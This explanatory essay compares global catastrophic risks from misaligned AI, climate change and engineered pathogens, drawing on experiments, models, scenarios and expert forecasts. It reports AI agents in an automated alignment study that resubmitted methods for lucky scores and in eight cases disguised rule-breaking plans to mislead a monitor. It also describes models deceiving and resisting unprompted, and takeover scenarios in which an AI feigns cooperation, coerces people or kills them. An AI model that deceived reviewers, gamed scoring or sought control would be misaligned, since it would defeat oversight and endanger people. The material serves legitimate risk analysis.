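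The experiments show that current models can deceive and resist without anyone asking them to, when this helps them reach a goal. That supports the idea of instrumental convergence, at least over a few steps. How often models behave this way depends so strongly on the wording of the prompt that the rates are not a reliable basis for estimating the chance of a takeover.

### Automated repair of known failures

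Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. They chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking and flattering users by agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models that anyone can download.

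The researchers scored each method by the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.60 to 0.70 on a test would have closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results. If a method left even one test unimproved, its overall score was zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easiest tests. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

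The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also held in most cases when another AI system questioned the models over several turns. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues had collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the best automated method beat the best human idea for each one. Chen and colleagues caution against reading much into this comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

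In a more ambitious trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, made training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is encouraging for the plan to use today's systems to align their successors, but the two models differed little in ability and Anthropic was testing its own models.

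The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed, or 2.4%. In most of these cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that broke the rules. Nobody had invented a scenario to tempt the agents, so the criticism about contrived settings applies much less here. The count includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and the monitor was itself a copy of Claude Opus 4.8.

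The study supports modest optimism. Carlsmith's argument requires alignment to be hard, and these agents made quick progress on ten kinds of misbehaviour that critics of AI often mention, but only because good tests for each one already existed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research has no such tests and depends on judgements that are hard to check. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Developers would release the next model wrongly believing it was safe.

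Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. They also did not test whether the improvements last through long training on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable. In the experiments on larger models, they rejected any method that made a model more likely to detect that it was being tested. This guards against the problem that OpenAI and Apollo found, but only to the extent that a model's output shows when it has detected a test.

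## What models and scenario studies show

Researchers can use models to study disasters that have never happened and could not ethically be staged, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions. Climate modellers take most of their assumptions from physics and can check them against past climates. Epidemiologists can measure how a natural virus spreads, but they have to assume the properties of an engineered one. Nobody has equations for what a misaligned AI system would do, so researchers write scenarios and look for steps that could fail.

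### How sensitive the climate is

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range as late as 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

The calculation itself is short. The Earth warms until it gives off the extra 3.9 watts per square metre that doubling carbon dioxide adds. If it gives off λ more watts per square metre for each degree of warming, then

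climate sensitivity = 3.9 ÷ λ.

If nothing changed except the temperature, λ would be about 3.2 and the sensitivity only 1.2°C. But warming also adds water vapour, melts reflective ice and changes the clouds. Together these effects cut λ to around 1.3, which raises the sensitivity to 3°C.

Because λ is in the denominator, lowering it raises the sensitivity more than increasing it by the same amount reduces the sensitivity. If λ is 0.4 lower than expected, the sensitivity rises by 1.3°C, to 4.3°C, but if it is 0.4 higher, the sensitivity falls by only 0.7°C, to 2.3°C. This is why scientists found it so hard to rule out very high sensitivities.

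They narrowed the range by combining separate kinds of evidence, most thoroughly in a 2020 review by Steven Sherwood and colleagues. Satellites and detailed simulations show how clouds respond to warming. Thermometer records show how much the world has warmed so far. Ice cores and sediments show how cold the last ice age was. The world was then about 6°C colder, and ice sheets, dust and lower greenhouse gas levels had reduced the energy it absorbed by roughly 8 watts per square metre. That suggests a sensitivity of

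6 ÷ 8 × 3.9°C ≈ 2.9°C.

Each kind of evidence alone allows a wide range of values for climate sensitivity, but the true value has to fit all of them. Suppose three kinds of evidence each make a sensitivity of 5°C a third as likely as 3°C. If their errors are independent, together they make it one twenty-seventh as likely. Values below 2°C now look very unlikely because clouds seem to amplify warming, and a value above 5°C would imply a colder ice age than the evidence shows.

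Some of the newest climate models have sensitivities above 5°C. The IPCC gave them less weight because they tend to simulate more warming in recent decades than thermometers recorded. James Hansen, whose group forecast the cooling after Pinatubo, still argues for about 4.5°C, partly because he thinks air pollution has hidden more of the warming than most scientists assume. Most of his colleagues are unconvinced, but his figure is within the IPCC's wider range of 2°C to 5°C, which it considers 90% likely to contain the true value.

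### Warming under current policies

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly report comparing countries' emissions with their climate targets. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the main projections from the latest edition, published in October. Warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 and rise further afterwards if current policies continue. It would reach 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges and then make similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets.

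The 66% attached to these projections is the chance that warming stays at or below the stated level, as Tandon and Keating (2025) explain in *UNEP* for the previous edition. OKO.press' *ONZ* (2026) instead describes a 66% probability that temperatures will rise by 2.6°C even if countries keep their pledges. On the correct reading, the central estimate is somewhat below 2.6°C, and there is a one-in-three chance that warming exceeds 2.6°C.

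Other projections are close. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, and another UNEP report, *Limiting Overshoot*, gives roughly 2.6°C, according to Carrier Management (2026). Differences this small matter little when assessing the risk of a global catastrophe. The change over the past decade is more important. Tandon and Keating report that the policies in place when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 would have led to just below 4°C.

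Progress has recently stalled. UNEP's projection for current policies is the same as a year earlier, and its projection for the pledges has risen from a range of 2.3°C to 2.5°C. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the report, attributes the worse outlook to the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

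The report also rules out keeping warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit. In the lowest pathway still considered possible, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and it is uncertain whether people can do so, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Global emissions would also have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Current pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

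#### The chance of exceeding 4°C

RAND's 2024 assessment of six hazards put the chance of warming above 4°C below 1%. Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, as a rough calculation shows. The likely range for warming per tonne of carbon dioxide extends about 40% either side of the central estimate. The calculation assumes that this uncertainty follows a bell curve and that there is a two-in-three chance of staying below 2.8°C. If the uncertainty applies only to future warming, on top of the 1.4°C that has already happened, the central estimate for total warming is 2.6°C and the chance of exceeding 4°C is about 0.2%. If it applies to all warming since the nineteenth century, that chance is about 5%.

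The true figure is probably between these two. Past warming is an imperfect guide to future warming because air pollution has masked part of the effect of greenhouse gases. Neither figure allows for governments abandoning their policies or for large feedbacks that the models omit.

Much higher estimates usually measure something different. In their 2015 book *Climate Shock*, the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of eventually exceeding 6°C at about 10% if greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide. That is 1.3 doublings from the level before 1750, so exceeding 6°C would require a climate sensitivity above about 4.5°C. The narrower range of 2021 still implies a 5% to 17% chance of that. Better knowledge of climate sensitivity has therefore done little to overturn their figure. RAND's far lower figure holds mainly if emissions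 stay well below the path that Wagner and Weitzman considered and warming is counted only to 2100, when the oceans will still be warming.

### Estimating tipping points

David Armstrong McKay and colleagues published the most widely used estimates of climate tipping points in 2022. They combined computer simulations, evidence from past climates and recent observations, and used their own judgement where these disagreed. The table gives some of their results.

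| Part of the climate system | Warming at which it tips | Range | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1–2°C | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3°C | About 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1–3°C | About 2,000 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2–6°C | About 100 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C | 1.4–8°C | About 50 years |

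Present warming of about 1.4°C is already within the threshold ranges for the reefs and both ice sheets. The ranges are wide because scientists have never observed most of these systems tipping, and because models produce different thresholds, or sometimes none.

The times in the last column matter as much as the temperatures. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about seven metres, which would flood many of the world's largest cities. But if that took thousands of years, people could move, though at enormous cost. A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, would be more dangerous over a single lifetime. It would cool northern Europe and shift the tropical rains that hundreds of millions of farmers depend on.

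A system close to tipping takes longer to recover from each disturbance, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Some researchers use this pattern to try to predict a collapse. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen looked for it in sea surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic, and estimated that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse around 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. Critics objected that those temperatures are only a rough substitute for measurements of the circulation itself, and that the date depends on a simple equation that may not describe the ocean. A 2025 study of 34 climate models found that the circulation weakened in all of them under extreme conditions but did not collapse completely.

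The economist Simon Dietz and colleagues estimated in 2021 that climate tipping points increase the economic damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide by about 25%, with a 10% chance that they more than double it. Other researchers think this is far too low because the underlying studies leave out wars, mass migration and failures of government. Physical climate models also leave these out, although the argument for a climate catastrophe depends most on them.

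### Weitzman's fat tail

Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in 2009 that the worst outcomes could dominate a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy even if they are very unlikely. His two main assumptions were that people suffer more from losing a dollar when they have few left, and that the distribution of possible outcomes has a fat tail, which means that probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse.

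A small example shows the effect of the first assumption. A common formula in economics measures the welfare lost when a society keeps only a share c of its income as

welfare loss = 1/c − 1.

Losing half of all income counts as 1, and losing three-quarters counts as 3. Now suppose that climate change has three possible results.

| Income lost | Probability | Share of the expected loss in money | Share of the expected loss in welfare |
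|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 57% | 18% |
| 20% | 9.9% | 41% | 16% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 2% | 65% |

The worst outcome, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 99% of income, barely affects the average loss in money but accounts for about two-thirds of the average loss in welfare. If it destroyed 99.9% of income, it would account for 95%. As the remaining income approaches zero, the average loss in welfare grows without limit.

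The fat tail comes from limited knowledge. In a normal bell curve, an outcome six standard deviations above the average has a chance of about one in a billion. But scientists must estimate the curve's spread from limited data, and they might get it wrong. Weitzman showed that allowing for this error makes the tail much fatter. With very little data, an equally extreme outcome can have a chance of about one in 200. In his model, the tail is fat enough to make the expected loss infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. He concluded that climate policy should resemble insurance against catastrophe more than an ordinary investment.

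Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute shares much of Weitzman's concern but rejects his welfare formula. Baum (2024) points out in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* that a society that consumes nothing is probably dead, so its welfare should be zero, but the formula makes it infinitely negative. If losing 99% of income counted as 20 in the example instead of 99, the worst outcome would still deserve attention, but it would no longer determine the result, because it would account for about 28% of the expected welfare loss.

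William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, used a similar approach and concluded that climate change might not be a dismal event. He argued that losses become infinite only if the probability distribution has a fat enough tail and people are averse enough to risk. If the climate turned out to be very sensitive to carbon dioxide, governments would also have decades of evidence to act on before the worst warming arrived, although they could not quickly remove the gas already in the air.

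The theorem also can't help a government with a limited budget choose between the three threats. As with carbon emissions, nobody can put a firm limit on the damage from an engineered virus or a misaligned AI system, so the same reasoning would make all three expected losses infinite. Weitzman recognised that some limit on losses is necessary in practice, but the result then depends heavily on the limit chosen. His argument is a good reason not to ignore unlikely disasters, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on preventing them.

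### Baum's argument from uncertainty

Baum treats a global catastrophe as any event whose severity exceeds some threshold, such as the death of 10% of humanity. If the central estimate of an event's severity is below the threshold, greater uncertainty usually makes it more likely that the true severity is above it. Baum's own argument does not depend on infinite losses.

Suppose, for illustration, that the central estimate for some disaster is the death of 5% of humanity. If the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, the chance of more than 10% dying is about 0.04%. If it is 3 points, the chance rises to nearly 5% with the same central estimate. Baum concludes that climate change should count as a global catastrophic risk until somebody shows that its chance of exceeding the threshold is zero or negligible.

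Baum criticises earlier writers for resolving uncertainty in favour of survival. Toby Ord, for example, noted that some coastal and mountain regions would stay cool enough for people even after 20°C of warming, and doubted that heat stress could destroy humanity's potential. Baum replies that people might be able to survive in such places and still fail to, perhaps because the soil was poor or the rains had moved.

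Baum also compares climate change with nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities could cause. In 1983, researchers using a very simple model predicted that temperatures in the middle latitudes could fall by up to 35°C, while later models gave about 10°C. Few people have studied how societies would respond, yet many researchers accept nuclear winter as a global catastrophic risk. In both cases, it is fairly clear how an extreme temperature change would kill people, but for a moderate change to be catastrophic, famine, disease and conflict would have to reinforce one another. Baum thinks it is inconsistent to call this mechanism credible for only one of the two threats.

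The comparison is fair, but it could equally justify less confidence about nuclear winter. On the statistics, Baum accepts that wider uncertainty adds nothing to the risk if it is all on the mild side, and if the central estimate were above the threshold, more uncertainty would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Most importantly, he does not estimate the size of the risk. His conclusion is therefore compatible with that of RAND's assessors, because a gap in the literature is not proof of safety. His reasoning supports keeping climate change on the list, but it would also support including almost any poorly understood danger.

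### Warming and the emergence of new viruses

Warming could also make pandemics more likely by driving many species uphill or towards the poles, where some will meet species they have never lived alongside. Viruses can then jump between them and sometimes later reach people.

In 2022 Colin Carlson and colleagues modelled how climate change could bring mammal species into contact for the first time and let them share viruses. For each of 3,139 species, they worked out which climates and habitats it lives in now and projected where it could live by 2070, limiting how far it could travel in that time. They then identified the pairs of species that would newly meet and estimated the chance that each pair would share a virus, using the known pattern that closely related mammals share more viruses.

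The model predicted about 4,000 new transmissions of viruses between species by 2070. Bats accounted for most of these, because they carry many viruses and can fly to new areas. Many of the encounters between species were in densely populated parts of Africa and Asia. Keeping warming below 2°C did not reduce the number of transmissions, since slower warming gives animals more time to follow the climate that suits them. Carlson and colleagues think much of the change may already have begun.

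The model covers virus transmission between wild mammals, but not from them to people. If one in 4,000 of these jumps eventually led to a human pandemic, warming would add one pandemic in about half a century. If one in 400 did, it would add ten. The model can't show which rate is more likely. It is good evidence that warming and pandemics are partly linked threats, but weak evidence about how many people will die.

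Researchers can estimate the risk of natural pandemics from the historical record. Marco Marani and colleagues studied epidemics since 1600 and found in 2021 that their sizes have a fat tail, meaning that very large ones are rarer than small ones but not vanishingly rare. They put the yearly chance of a pandemic as intense as that of 1918 at between 0.3% and 1.9%, depending on the period. Researchers can't estimate the risk from engineered viruses this way, because the record contains no pandemic caused by one.

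### Assumptions in models of engineered outbreaks

When a new natural disease appears, epidemiologists estimate its reproduction number and fatality rate from the early cases, and revise these estimates as more people fall ill. A hypothetical engineered virus has no cases to study, so modellers have to choose how easily it spreads, how deadly it is and when infected people become infectious, and these choices largely determine the result.

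Researchers can disagree about the properties of even a familiar virus. In 2001 former American officials took part in Dark Winter, an exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. Its designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, and their worst projection was a million deaths. Other researchers estimated from past outbreaks that each patient would infect about 3.5 to 6 others. In the third round of infection, one initial case leads to 1,000 new cases if each person infects ten others, but 125 if each infects five.

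Estimates of the risk from laboratory accidents vary widely. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated that each year of work on contagious, virulent flu in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplying this by the possible death tolls gave an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year of work in one laboratory. Ron Fouchier replied that in his own laboratory an infection that spread to other people would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

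Fouchier's estimated interval is more than twice the age of the universe, and his estimate makes the event over three million times rarer than the lower of the Lipsitch and Inglesby estimates. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the accident record of American high-security laboratories in general, while Fouchier adjusted for his own laboratory's extra precautions, such as protective clothing and staff vaccination, by multiplying their effects together. These precautions do reduce the risk, but multiplying their effects exaggerates the protection if several can fail for the same reason, such as a tired worker ignoring the rules. Fouchier's figure is hard to believe, though he was right that the average laboratory is an imperfect guide to his.

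Epidemic models are more reliable when they compare responses. If each patient infects three others and each round of infection takes five days, health officials who act fifteen days later face 27 times as many new cases. The multiple depends on the assumptions, but early detection helps against every virus whose spread people can slow. Governments can therefore use these models to decide what to prepare, even though the models cannot show how likely an attack or accident is.

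### RAND's study of AI and extinction

There is no historical record or measured reproduction number for an AI takeover. In 2025 three RAND researchers instead tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not consider whether an AI system would want to kill everyone. Their leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American.

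They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** The team concluded that AI probably could not cause extinction by launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too widely dispersed, and the soot would be less than the dust and ash that followed the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Pathogens.** They considered this a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a deadlier attack was possible in principle, but an AI system would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
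- **Geoengineering.** Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. Some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries or longer, and the team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them would be enough.

Emissions on the scale of RAND's scenario would be difficult to hide. In 2018, scientists used air samples to discover that somebody was making a banned refrigerant gas, even though the unexplained emissions were only about 13,000 tonnes a year. The quantity in RAND's scenario is more than 10,000 times larger. People would therefore probably notice long before the danger was irreversible, and the scenario works only if they can't or won't stop it.

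Vermeer's team found that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction by any route. It would have to adopt that as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help it or to overlook what it was doing. It would also have to keep itself running after society collapsed, because killing the last survivors would take further work. Vermeer thinks developers could create a system with all four, perhaps by accident, and concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone.

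These four conditions are the study's most useful result, because researchers can check for progress towards each one. The study is less reliable as an upper limit on the danger, because it covered only three methods and a system that outperformed people at science might find others. Failing to find an easy way to kill everyone is weaker evidence than finding one would have been.

#### Loss of control before extinction

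Critics reply that the study considers events in the wrong order. Humans could lose control long before extinction, and taking control does not require killing everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands capitulated within a day. An AI system with similar power over people could take its time over anything that followed. It could give orders, pay for help and prevent organised resistance, which would make RAND's second and third conditions much easier to meet.

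This is a strong objection to using the study as evidence that AI poses little existential risk, but it does not refute the narrower finding that killing everyone directly would be very hard. The Dutch comparison also leaves out that the German army had already invaded with tanks and paratroopers and was threatening to bomb more cities. An AI system would need some comparable means of coercion, or enough influence that it didn't need any. Carlsmith's premises concern whether an AI system could acquire either, which RAND's calculations about warheads and gases do not cover.

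### Grading the *AI 2027* scenario

Scenarios can also describe how AI might develop month by month. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In this scenario, by March 2027 a leading company has built AI systems that can do the work of its best programmers, and these systems then speed up AI research. In one of its two endings, a misaligned system pretends to cooperate until it no longer needs people, and kills them in 2030.

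Because the scenario includes dates and numbers, people can check its early parts. In early 2026 its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the things they could measure had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected coding systems to solve 85% of the problems in a standard software test by mid-2025, and the best result that summer was about 75%. They also found that most of their descriptions of what AI would be like were about right.

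If everything continued at 65% of the predicted speed, an event that the scenario places 23 months after publication would take

23 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 35 months.

The AI programmers would then arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027. That is a short delay for a forecast many people had dismissed as science fiction. But small errors in the predicted pace could grow, since most of the later events depend on AI speeding up AI research.

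One of the forecasts behind the scenario shows how sensitive such models are. It used the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a person needs for them, and assumed in one version that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the total time for all later doublings is also limited:

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

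The model predicts that AI systems will be able to do tasks of unlimited length within 50 months, whether they start with tasks of one minute or one hour. If the doubling time were constant, the dates would depend much more on the starting length and on how long a task has to be before it counts as the work of a whole programmer. A critic who writes as titotal pointed out in 2025 that the model gives this result from either starting point, and argued that the data did not justify the model's curve. Kokotajlo and his colleagues accepted some of the criticism and later built a new model.

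The grades deserve some caution because the authors graded their own predictions, and only for one year. For that year the scenario described unreliable assistants and growing investment, and many forecasters expected something similar. The authors did better than sceptics who thought progress was about to stop, so there is reason to take their next few predictions seriously. But none of the graded predictions concerned a system that hides its goals for years or takes power from people. The Pinatubo forecast tested some of the physics that governs greenhouse warming, whereas a correct forecast of AI test scores does not test the claim that more capable systems will turn against their developers.

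## What experts forecast and what the public fears

When neither past events nor models can give the chance of a catastrophe, researchers ask for estimates, usually from specialists in the threat or from superforecasters. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts on short-run questions have proved unusually accurate. The two groups' typical estimates of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen differ by a factor of a hundred.

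### Toby Ord's estimates

The best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 for AI systems with the wrong goals, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. His total for all causes was 1 in 6.

Ord explained the AI figure as the product of two guesses. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would build machines more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Surveys of AI researchers gave some support to the 50%, but the 20% was his own judgement. He chose the figure for engineered pandemics without a similar calculation, after considering how quickly biotechnology was getting cheaper, how often pathogens had escaped from laboratories and what states had done in their weapons programmes.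 For climate change, much of the risk came from the possibility that the climate was far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than scientists expected.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude" rather than to be very precise, and adds that readers might still anchor on them too strongly. Ord also allowed for the precautions he expected people to take, so 1 in 10 is not his estimate for a world that ignores the problem.

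A chance per century is hard to compare with yearly risks such as floods or car accidents. A constant yearly chance p that adds up to P over the century satisfies 1 − P = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, so

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100).

| Threat | Ord's chance in 100 years | Constant yearly chance | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 10% | 0.105% | 1 in 950 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.034% | 1 in 2,950 |
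| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 |

The yearly figures are misleading because none of these risks is constant. The AI argument is about systems more capable than any in 2020, so the risk that year was close to zero. If all of Ord's 10% fell within twenty years, the yearly chance during that period would be about 0.53%, or five times the figure in the table. Afterwards it might be very low, because people would already have either solved the problem or lost control. The climate risk grows as emissions accumulate, so most of it comes late in the century. It is less clear whether the risk from engineered viruses is rising or falling, since the tools for making them are getting cheaper while vaccines and detection improve.

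Similar estimates can also cover very different periods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Ord's 1 in 10 covers a century and includes outcomes that people survive. A constant risk of 10% per decade would compound to about 65% over a century.

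Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, gave no new risk estimates and said none of his old ones had changed much. He thought the climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading well below the worst pathway and the IPCC had narrowed its range for climate sensitivity. He saw no clear direction in pandemic risk. Scientists had developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten, but governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

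His view of AI was mixed too. He thought language models had learned a great deal about human values from their training text, and that they were not inherently agents, which made the classic takeover scenario less directly applicable. But the largest companies in the world had started to race one another. His point about agents is weaker now, since developers have turned language models into agents and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

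### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament to see whether superforecasters and specialists could agree on better estimates of catastrophic risks. The 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters, first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with people from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could change their forecasts at each stage.

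The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations. Accuracy prizes work for questions about the next few years, but participants could not expect to collect them for forecasts about 2100 or human extinction. For distant questions, the institute also asked participants to predict what other participants would answer. If careful people tend to get close to the truth, working out the truth is a good way to predict their answers. But the method also rewards participants who correctly guess the prevailing opinion.

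The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
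| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary, gives the totals in the last two rows. Both groups considered AI more dangerous than engineered pathogens. They also roughly agreed on how often an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. For engineered pathogens, the same division gives about 1% and 33%, a very large gap even for such a crude method. The superforecasters' figure fits better with the arithmetic of epidemics, in which even a virus that kills everyone it infects leaves many survivors.

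The experts' pathogen figures also come from very few people. The institute asked the pathogen questions only in surveys before and after the main tournament. Fourteen specialists in biological risk answered the first survey and seven answered the second. The organisers had recruited some of the experts for their work on existential risk, and people who choose that career probably start out more worried than other biologists.

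Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* describes the original hope that expert knowledge and forecasting skill would combine to produce agreed numbers, but after four months of argument the groups still disagreed in most categories. The institute later brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds within a few years. They expected the best question to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20 points. But when asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%, so much of their disagreement was about what would happen this century.

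#### The missing climate question

The tournament's climate questions were about temperatures and technologies such as carbon capture, not the probability that climate change would kill 10% of humanity or cause extinction, so readers cannot use its forecasts to rank warming against AI and engineered viruses on one scale. This limits any assessment that borrows the tournament's figures, including one by a Lancet Commission.

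The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, engineered and natural pathogens, and natural disasters such as asteroid impacts add up to about 8%, while their median for a catastrophe from any cause was 9%. This leaves about one percentage point for everything else, including climate change. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up, so this remainder could easily be off by more than one percentage point. The five-year limit also makes climate change less likely to qualify as a catastrophe. If warming killed 800 million people evenly over 50 years, only 80 million would die in any five-year period, too few to qualify.

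#### How the short-run forecasts fared

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on standard AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

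Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but that doesn't establish that they are right about AI extinction. The four AI questions are close to a single test, since the same advances drove all the results. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. The AI results are a good reason to expect dangerous capabilities sooner than the superforecasters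 did, but they don't show whether such systems would act against people.

Individual participants also did no better than two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Many questions favoured these rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming that nothing will change is useless, however, for forecasting a disaster that has never occurred. The group medians were considerably more accurate than most individuals' forecasts.

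### Newer surveys of experts

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about extinction since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. On the general question, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

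AI researchers' estimates vary widely around the median of 10%. A quarter answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, so the median is close to very few of their answers. Hanania cites these figures in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is too strong, because three-quarters of the researchers gave at least 1%, which is far from negligible for an event this bad.

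Small changes of wording also alter the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey round, which had 2,778 researchers. Those asked about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance gave a median of 5%. Others were asked only about cases where people lose control of AI, and their median was 10%, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. The 2024 survey had a similar problem with dates. Researchers put the year when machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people at 2042, but the year when every occupation can be automated at 2098, and nobody has fully explained the 56-year difference.

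Researchers worried about AI may also have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust the method is, but with a 10% response rate, this bias could still be large. The survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. It is hard to tell whether their absence raises or lowers the result, because they know the newest systems best but also earn their living from them.

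Estimates from smaller groups clearly depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question among people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard, even before they heard the talk. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the existential-risk and AI safety communities gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

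| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
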